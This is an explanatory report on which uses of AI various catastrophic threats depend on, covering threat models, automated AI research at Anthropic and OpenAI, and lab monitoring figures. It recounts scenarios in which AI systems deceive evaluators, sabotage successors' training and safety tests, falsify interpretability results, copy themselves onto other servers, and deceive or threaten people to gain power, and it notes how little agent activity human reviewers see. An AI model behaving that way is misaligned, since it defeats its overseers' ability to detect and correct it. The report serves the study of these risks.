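# Which Uses of AI Each Catastrophic Threat Depends On

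## What is a deployment channel, and when does a catastrophe depend on one?

Researchers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have different events in mind. Some fear that AI systems could escape human control. Others fear that people could use AI to build a weapon or seize a government, or that humans could slowly lose their say over society because AI has taken over the work that gave them influence. Each of these events would require AI to be in use in a particular setting, such as a chat window or a factory. A deployment channel is one such kind of use, through which AI affects the world. A catastrophe depends on a channel if, without that channel, it could not happen or would be much less likely or less severe.

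This matters for anyone judging the danger from outside. The number of people who chat with an AI assistant is informative if a catastrophe depends on chat, but nearly useless if it depends on a research team of fifty people inside one company.

### Threat models and their three families

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares building one to how NASA studies ways a space mission could go badly wrong. Engineers need to show only that a failure is plausible enough to investigate, not that it will happen. Some threat models are conditional. Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades and that change will stay slow enough for people to follow, then asks what could still go wrong.

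Older safety fields, such as nuclear power and aviation, have fairly firm ideas about what such an account should contain. Drawing on these fields, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends including the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm. It reserves the term "threat modeling" for cases where an adversary intends the harm. Bales uses the term more broadly, which is more useful for comparing catastrophes because nobody intends some of them.

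Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, limit or stop AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on severe cases, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. It names three conditions: the systems must be capable of undermining control, they must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. The usual worry about tendency is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Deployment channels describe the third condition, opportunity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it.

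Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm or take power, for example by breaking into a power grid's computers or making a pathogen. The AI system may work exactly as its user wishes.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they could not function without people, and that people would lose influence step by step as AI replaced them. This gradual disempowerment requires neither an attacker nor a sudden takeover.

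Authors define these families differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists a "gradual loss of control" as well as a sudden one. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a "passive" loss of control, in which societies come to rely on AI for important decisions. Both categories overlap with gradual disempowerment, but the overlap matters little if one compares the chains of events and ignores the labels.

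### The five channels

AI has too many uses to examine one by one. Five broad channels are enough to tell the main threats apart.

In the consumer chat channel, individuals talk to a general AI assistant or companion, for example to ask it to plan a trip.

In firm workflows, an organization such as a company, hospital or ministry uses AI in its processes, but people still hold the jobs. In an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's site AI as Normal Technology, a doctor dictates notes and AI transcribes them.

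Labor substitution is the use of AI to do work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. For example, a publisher that once paid a freelance translator now runs the text through an AI system instead. Bengio and colleagues report research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release.

Automated research is AI doing research and development. At an AI company, a system might design a training experiment, analyze the results and write code for its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that its model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

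Physical production is AI directing robots, laboratories, factories, weapons or supply chains. A military drone that pursues a target without a pilot belongs here.

Firm workflows and labor substitution are hard to tell apart because both can involve identical software. The difference lies in what the employer does next. Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers who each settle 20 claims a day, and an AI tool raises each handler's rate to 25. If the insurer gains enough customers to bring in 250 claims a day, all ten people keep their jobs and the tool is part of a firm workflow. If claims stay at 200 a day, eight people can do the work, and the tool has substituted for two. A 25% gain is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues put most measured gains in real workplaces between 15% and 30%. They also warn that it is often hard to predict whether a given system will displace workers or complement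 them. An employer that dismisses no one but stops hiring juniors is also substituting AI for labor, though this is harder to see.

It is also hard to separate research on AI from research in other sciences. "Automated research" means research on AI itself unless another science is named, because only research on AI feeds directly back into the systems that do it. An AI system that does AI research can help build a better AI researcher, while a program that predicts protein structures, such as AlphaFold 3, may transform biology without getting any better at its own task. Research on AI includes some engineering, such as designing AI chips and preparing training data. It doesn't include everything AI companies do with their own systems. Kwon and Casper point out that these companies may also use them to moderate content or tune the algorithms that hold users' attention, and those uses are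 firm workflows. An AI system that not only proposes a biology experiment but also runs the laboratory robots that carry it out is involved in physical production as well as research.

### Access routes

A channel is what people use AI for, and an access route is how they get the model. They can get it in four ways: from inside the company that developed it, through a hosted service that runs on the provider's computers, by downloading its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), or by stealing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) stresses that theft doesn't require a public release.

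The same underlying model could plan a subscriber's vacation, summarize files for an insurer, replace that insurer's call center, design experiments at the company that built it, and steer a warehouse robot. These uses cover all five channels, and the model might reach its users by any of the four routes.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction within AI companies. It defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. It then separates "privileged access", meaning who gets to use the system, from "privileged application", meaning the valuable purposes the company uses it for, such as AI research. The two often coincide, but an outsider with downloaded weights can do AI research, and an employee with access to an unreleased model can use it to draft a sales pitch.

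The channel still matters because it determines which safeguards stand between a user and a harmful result. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for internal use. A system used inside the company may also have permission to change code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where nobody is monitoring.

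Closing a route is therefore different from closing a channel. If a company withdraws its hosted model, outside customers lose access to it in every channel, but the company's own staff can still use the model for research. An effective ban on AI-directed weapons would close part of one channel, however the weapon's maker obtained the model.

### Capability, adoption and diffusion

Capability is what an AI system can do, usually as measured in a test. Adoption happens when people or organizations start to use it. Diffusion is the longer process in which use spreads and habits, organizations and laws change around it. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives an example from legal work: engineers create a new language model, someone turns it into a research tool for lawyers, and law firms eventually take it up in large numbers.

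Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path more finely, into capabilities, products, users learning to work with the products, and changes to organizations and institutions. Each step has its own speed limit. They complain that published statistics on how many people or firms use AI, or how often, don't separate these steps. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included those who used it for transcription. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

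Capability scores can mislead in the other direction. Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a high score on a biology test is only an input to a threat model, and someone still has to work out how the capability would lead to deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That view still leaves room for worry about AI laboratories, because Stix and colleagues count use inside the developer as deployment, so a model that no customer has used may already be deployed.

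Threats differ in how widely AI must be used for them to occur. A small terrorist group would need a capable model and one member who can use it. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires AI to be in use across most of society.

### The channel-closing test

The test of whether a threat depends on a channel is what would happen to the threat if the channel were closed and everything else stayed the same. The channel is required if the threat could no longer occur, amplifying if the threat would become less likely or less severe, and incidental if the threat would continue much as before.

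Probabilities make the definitions more precise. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe with every channel open, and *q* its probability with one channel closed. The channel is required if *q* is zero or close to it, amplifying if *q* is clearly smaller than *p* but still well above zero, and incidental if the two are about equal. A channel can also amplify by making the harm larger at the same probability. Nobody has trustworthy values of *p* or *q* for AI catastrophes, so in practice we have to classify channels by reasoning about the scenario.

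A bank fraud shows how the test works. A gang plans to empty a dormant account. The bank pays out large sums only after an employee in its payments department releases the transfer, so the gang has bribed one of these employees. The gang also needs the customer's account details, which the bribed employee cannot see. It can use a fake e-mail to trick the customer into revealing them, or buy them from a data thief. An accomplice is ready to impersonate the customer if the bank calls to check, as it does for half of such transfers. The gang has also built a website for the fake company that will receive the money, but nobody at the bank will look at it.

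The insider is the equivalent of a required channel, because no money moves without the insider. The accomplice is amplifying, because without the accomplice the fraud fails whenever the bank telephones, which halves the chance of success. The website is incidental. The false e-mail and the data thief are substitutes. Without the e-mail, the gang would buy the details from the thief, and without the thief, it would get them by e-mail, but without both, the fraud fails. A test that closes one channel at a time will make each look incidental and miss their importance.

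Engineers represent this with a fault tree. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, an AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events of which at least one must occur. The fraud needs the insider AND (the e-mail OR the thief). The tree's minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of events sufficient for the outcome. Leaving aside the risk of a telephone check, the fraud has two: insider with e-mail, and insider with thief. A required channel is one that appears in every minimal cut set. If a threat needs two channels together, both appear in every set, and closing either stops it.

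The verdict can be wrong if the list of alternatives is incomplete. If the gang could also release the transfer with malware, it would not need the insider. With AI, the overlooked alternative may be as ordinary as a textbook or a hired expert. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) makes this point with the concept of marginal risk, which means that a model adds danger only if it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Researchers measure the difference as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other available help. The verdict can also change with circumstances. If the bank dropped its release rule, the gang would no longer need the insider. Because there is no consensus on which capabilities are dangerous, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) urges policymakers to concentrate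 on circumstances of this kind, which lie outside the model.

The weakest part of the test is the phrase "everything else unchanged", because channels affect one another. Chatbot subscriptions help pay for research. Developers also use feedback from users to improve their systems, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Internal deployment affects external deployment too, and Kwon and Casper call it "upstream" because the systems a company uses privately shape what it later sells. The test assumes that the research budget would stay intact if consumer chat closed, but in reality it would not. A verdict of "incidental" therefore covers only the direct path to catastrophe. Whether the channel also supplies money, data or better systems to a more dangerous one is a separate question. Substitutes matter there as well, since a company that lost its subscribers might, for a while, fund the same research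 with investors' money.

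## Does an AI takeover need wide adoption, or only use inside AI companies?

An AI takeover is the most severe form of loss of control, in which AI systems gain power over people and people cannot get it back. In several of the best-known accounts, the decisive events happen inside one AI company, and customers may never have used the model involved. These accounts do not require society to have first put AI in charge of its offices, power grids and armies.

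### Where Carlsmith's argument assumes deployment

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the takeover argument into six premises. It focuses on APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help those plans. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned APS system would often have a reason to seek it.

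Carlsmith asked how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it had.

| Premise | Probability (2021) | Does it assume deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Yes, people must want to use them |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes, someone must be tempted to deploy the unsafe ones |
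| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Yes, explicitly |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Yes, it builds on premise 4 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | No |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He puts little weight on the exact figure, because the product ranges from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones.

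Four of the six premises involve deployment, but deployment, as Carlsmith defines it, doesn't require wide adoption. He counts a system as deployed once it leaves the testing environment and gains influence in the real world, even if that influence consists only of people following its instructions. An agent that designs training experiments at an AI company would count as soon as the company acted on its results. Carlsmith also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its test environment without anyone deciding to release it.

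Wide adoption still matters in Carlsmith's account because he expects many different actors to build or use APS systems, and some of them to be careless. If 20 companies each ran an independent 3% risk of a disastrous failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 46%. Real companies' risks would not be independent, since many would share training methods and therefore flaws, but more users would usually mean more chances of failure. Carlsmith worries about many useful systems, used by many actors, that behave well until they are used in a situation nobody tested. He does not assume that AI rapidly improves itself or that a single system comes to dominate the world.

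### The short route through one company

Other authors describe a route with far fewer users. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer.

Magma rewards Alex when human evaluators or automatic scores rate its work highly. Alex learns to plan and learns a great deal about its evaluators. Because the evaluators make mistakes, a model that sometimes misleads them scores higher than one that is always honest. As long as Magma has firm control, Alex's best strategy is to look safe in every test, so Magma finds no reason to hold it back.

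Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to the internet and has them research subjects such as computer chips, robots and AI training software. Cotra calls this deployment, though it requires no outside users. Better chips let Magma run more copies, and better training makes each copy more capable, so the research accelerates. Soon Magma's staff cannot judge individual decisions and can reward only broad results, such as rising profits.

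Cotra argues that at some point the copies could get more reward by seizing the machinery that records it than by continuing to please people. Taking control would also help Alex achieve any other goals it had acquired in training. If the copies tried too early and failed, Magma would penalize the attempt, and they would probably learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra's conclusion assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this style of training keeps working at larger scale, and that companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She adopted the first and third assumptions to make the problem clear, not because she believed them. She also thought events were very unlikely to unfold exactly this way. She considered it most likely that progress would be slower and that AI systems would learn much of what they know from their predecessors'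 years of deployment. In that case, outside customers would help create the dangerous system even if none of them ever used the final version.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and numbers for a similar route. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research. The effect is measured by a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with Agent-1, which it also sells. It keeps the next two models for its own research. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to three in January 2027, and Agent-3 raises it to four in March. By the middle of 2027, most of the company's research is automated and the multiplier has reached ten, which results in Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

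Supervision falls behind because people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. OpenBrain therefore uses Agent-2 to help monitor it. Later, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the company's AI reports false results from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, and aligns successor models with itself. OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival, and neither country can stop without giving the other the lead.

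Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", quicker than most of the team expected. The scenario shows that someone can write out the whole chain of events in detail while giving outside customers almost no role in creating the dangerous system, but it isn't evidence that any of those events will happen.

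### The misalignment cycle

Both stories depend most on the step where one AI system shapes the next. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines that step without inventing a company. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. It defines "handoff" as the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents inside the developer, and divides this transfer into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as what to study or whether to release a model.

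Their "misalignment cycle" begins when a company unknowingly gives part of this process to a misaligned agent. The agent can affect its successor's training by tampering with the data, corrupting the system that scores the model's answers, or slowing down research meant to detect misalignment. It can also sabotage the tests that the successor has to pass. The company then puts the successor to work, believing it is safe. The successor is also misaligned, but more capable, and it helps build the next model.

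Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, or on the explosive progress that might follow. The cycle could run at an ordinary pace, with a company releasing a new model every six months and people still making every major decision. If agents prepare the training data and do most of the checking, a flaw could still pass from one model to the next for years. The agent is dangerous because it is an insider whose work nobody fully inspects. Faster progress would increase the danger by leaving people less time to notice flaws.

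The same authors expect inspection to weaken for three reasons. People see only what other AI systems have filtered for them. The volume of work pushes reviewers to approve work they don't understand or to delegate the review to AI as well. And as agents move from running experiments to choosing research priorities, it becomes harder to say what would count as a mistake.

The argument has a gap, because a misaligned agent could keep the cycle going on purpose only if it could give its successor the aims it wanted, and human researchers can't yet do that reliably with their own models. An agent that saw the difficulty might have less reason to try. But a failed attempt would not necessarily help people, since it could leave a successor whose aims match neither the agent's nor the company's. An agent that only cut corners on safety tests could do similar damage without a plan. Companies also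 can't count on their tests to catch the result. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

### Why the last human steps matter

Companies have a commercial reason to remove the people who remain in the process. Pistillo and colleagues explain it with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the speed-up of the whole job is:

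1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, with its steps done one after another. AI now does 90 days of that work ten times faster, in 9 days, but people still spend 10 days reviewing results and deciding what to try next. The project now takes 19 days, about 5.3 times faster. If people did only one day of the work and AI did the other 99 days' worth at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 10.9 days, about 9.2 times faster.

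In the 19-day version, people do a tenth of the original work but account for more than half of the time. Speeding up the agents further would achieve little, because even infinitely fast agents could not get the project below 10 days. Removing people achieves more, and each further percentage point of automation adds more than the last. Going from 90% to 91% automation adds about 0.26 to the speed-up, and going from 98% to 99% adds about 0.70. The pressure to automate is therefore greatest for the last work that people still do. That work is likely to be review and authorization, which are the most dangerous steps to automate because they are where someone might catch a misaligned agent.

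The formula's biggest omission is computing power. An AI experiment occupies chips for hours or weeks, however quickly an agent wrote the code for it. If 30 of the original 100 days went to waiting for training runs, the project could run at most about 3.3 times faster, even if everything else took no time. *AI 2027* includes a similar limit. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because of other bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. The multiplier also covers only algorithms, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, a tenfold multiplier would make overall progress about 5.5 times faster.

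Other omissions could make research faster than the formula predicts. Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed, but better researchers might choose more informative experiments or find ways to run them on fewer chips. Steps can also overlap, so that people review one result while agents produce the next. And each new model could raise both *p* and *s*. With all these omissions, the formula is a poor forecast of how fast automated research would go, but it is much more useful for explaining why a company in a race would want fewer people involved.

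### Does capability need adoption to become power?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build a world-changing system mostly in-house, or that such a system's abilities alone would give it power. They point out that modern humans control their environment far more than their ancestors did, with almost identical genes, and conclude that power can grow without a similar rise in intelligence.

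Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an account of their case that both men reviewed in draft, describes the path from new methods to changed institutions as a loop, in which each stage produces lessons that earlier stages need. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within about three hours of training, but Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop because the company had to test each improvement on real roads. If running a company or a political campaign is more like driving than like chess, an AI system can't master it inside a data center.

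Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI has little room to outperform people at some tasks. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, both of which would be useful to an AI system plotting a takeover. They expect businesses to keep people in supervisory roles because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They also have doubts about automated AI research, since more papers don't automatically mean more progress. They cite a study of over a billion citations which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in crowded fields.

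*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. More important for takeover, the group's AI 2027 scenario needs only three kinds of adopter: AI companies, the government and the military. The usual obstacles to diffusion have little force inside an AI company, which faces few regulations, employs experts in using AI, and already uses its latest models. Some teenagers can drive after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the long feedback loop for self-driving cars may reflect how much data current AI systems need, which could change. The reply concedes that robots and retrofitted factories face higher barriers.

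This argument is convincing about adoption inside AI companies but less so about what happens next, because it relies on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that a company could reach superintelligence without lessons from the outside world.

The two sides narrowed their disagreement in November 2025 in a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research mostly shifts the bottleneck to another part, so progress accelerates but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived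 within a decade, that alignment remains unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both say that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

The two sides still disagree about where strong AGI could come from. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI requires a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast it could be built. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if recursive self-improvement occurs. The evidence that would most change their minds would therefore come from inside AI companies, where outsiders have the least access to information.

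### Closing the outside channels

Suppose AI companies kept their models, computers and research budgets but had no outside customers. Nobody would chat with an assistant, no hospital or insurer would use a model, and no employer would replace staff with one. Would an AI takeover still be a threat?

A company with no customers could still create a dangerous system. Its agents could do AI research, influence the training of their successors and weaken the tests. Having no customers is plausible, at least for the most capable models. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their best systems only in-house, possibly for the systems' entire working lives, and suggest that companies may cut back external releases to stay ahead of competitors. On the direct path, then, creating the system doesn't require consumer chat, firm workflows or labor substitution.

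A takeover could still depend on wide adoption indirectly, through money and experience. In 2026 the fictional OpenBrain earns $35 billion, spends $40 billion on computing and makes $200 billion in capital investments. Investors presumably provide such sums because they expect customers later. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about feedback from the real world, a company without customers could never gain the experience needed to build a system capable of taking over. If Cotra's slower future is right, outside use would at least help. A company might find substitutes for that experience, though. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves working through long tasks, and also trains its models on a growing collection of simulated tasks. I expect such substitutes to work best for coding and AI research, where a company can run the experiments itself, and worst for skills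 like politics.

Closing automated research instead would block the short route, which consists of AI doing AI research. Carlsmith's broader argument would still hold, because human researchers could build misaligned systems and sell them to thousands of organizations, which might lose control of them through ordinary use. Automated research is therefore required for the short route, but it amplifies the threat of takeover in general.

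To take over, a dangerous AI system inside a company would have to reach the outside world, but it could do that without any customers using it. Its developer might give it internet access or follow its advice, a government might adopt it, or a spy might steal it. In AI 2027, the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The scenario leaves in doubt how well it could do this over weeks.

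Carlsmith lists ways such a system could gain power and obstacles it would face. It could hack computers, but AI may have helped improve their defenses. It could steal or earn money, rent computers, and get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Developing new technology would give it more power, but might require laboratories and factories large enough for people to notice. Carlsmith considers it a serious possibility that the system would fail at this stage. Even assuming misaligned AI had already caused a trillion dollars in damage, he gave it only a 40% chance of going on to disempower humanity.

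Wide adoption makes this last stage, acting on the world, easier. A society that runs on AI has more computers to rent or hijack, more automated equipment to commandeer, and more officials who are used to doing what a model recommends. The outside channels therefore amplify this stage, though they are incidental to creating the system. How much they amplify it depends partly on whether a takeover needs robots and automated factories or could use hired and deceived people for the physical work.

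## How much AI research do AI systems now do, and what has gone wrong?

The short route to an AI takeover depends on AI systems doing much of the research inside a few companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Most of these figures describe what goes into research, such as which tasks AI performs or how long agents run. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes such figures from the speed at which models improve. That speed is closer to what matters for takeover, but it can be measured only after a company has trained the better models, and someone must still separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers and extra computing power.

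### Anthropic's automation index

Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The company released the figure on September 17 and plans to publish such measures regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the reason: AI has begun to automate more of its own development, and the public needs more information about it.

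The percentage depends on a six-level automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI has no part in a task at AL0 and works entirely alone at AL5. AL1 and AL2 cover lighter help than the levels above them. Pistillo and colleagues describe AL3, "AI collaborates", as agents doing large chunks of the work under close direction while people make the decisions and join the pieces together. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes AL4, "AI leads", as the level at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

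Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new filter for training data makes a model better at arithmetic. At AL3, the researcher might ask an agent for the filter and then for a training script, checking each before moving on, and then decide which results to compare. At AL4, the researcher would give the agent the question and review what it produced.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3 itself. Claude did none of the work entirely alone.

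To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Claude therefore supplied many of its own ratings. Its errors could run in either direction, and a second Claude model offers limited protection because the two may share blind spots. The cutoffs between levels can also make a steady change look like a leap. If researchers gradually went from checking an agent every ten minutes to every two hours, the rater would at some point move the whole task from AL3 to AL4. Claude's role almost certainly grew between February and August, but probably not by a factor of 26.

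Anthropic also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic statement that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so the agents don't add as much labor as 30,000 extra employees would. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, as Amdahl's law would predict.

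Counts of code have the same weakness. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) explains why a surge in code may overstate the gain in research. AI may write more lines to do the same job. Researchers may also produce code because it is fun, or because AI has made it easy to write things nobody would have bothered with before. METR considers the possibility that AI speeds up this last kind of work more than twentyfold but that the code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code, in which case twenty such programs would be worth between one and four ordinary ones.

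Anthropic surveyed employees for its February 2026 risk report, but in a May review METR (2026) found that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample size, framing and coarse questions weakened the survey, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The figures on oversight are clearer. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Since only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity, or one transcript in a million. For OpenAI, they infer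 that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions go to further review. It is unknown how much misbehavior the monitors miss, and a low blocking rate could mean either that agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) uses a different unit, the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent runtime. It states that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

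According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of runtime per eight-hour human day. A researcher could reach that total by running four agents in parallel for a little over six hours each. The total also includes the hours run by any helpers the agents launch.

Runtime is a poor measure of research output. An agent that spends six hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding a better training method. If a researcher gives the same problem to five agents and keeps the best answer, the runtime is five times as long for one result. A faster model could lower the total by finishing the same work sooner. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the ratio had risen to 5.7 by November, an increase of 84% in about three months, but nobody at OpenAI has suggested that research output rose by the same amount.

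The measure is also imprecise, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its records cover most but not all use of coding agents. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed over $7,000.

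OpenAI's data on success better measure useful work. The company had an AI classifier group the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would need, and judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

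This qualifies OpenAI's announcement that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system evidently still needs close supervision. The data also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. These probably include many open-ended tasks, where agents tend to be weaker, so the true success rate across all research may be lower.

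The kind of research work that AI agents do is also changing. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Writing code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown significantly too.

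OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because of bottlenecks. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

### Has progress itself become faster?

The best public evidence on output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

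They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score now rises about as much in one year as it used to in two. The size of the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
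|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last figure fits poorly with the claim that progress has doubled. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump, with little change in the pace before or after it. Anthropic's newer internal models make that argument much harder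 to defend.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI mostly assists researchers, and according to Globaia, METR found that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

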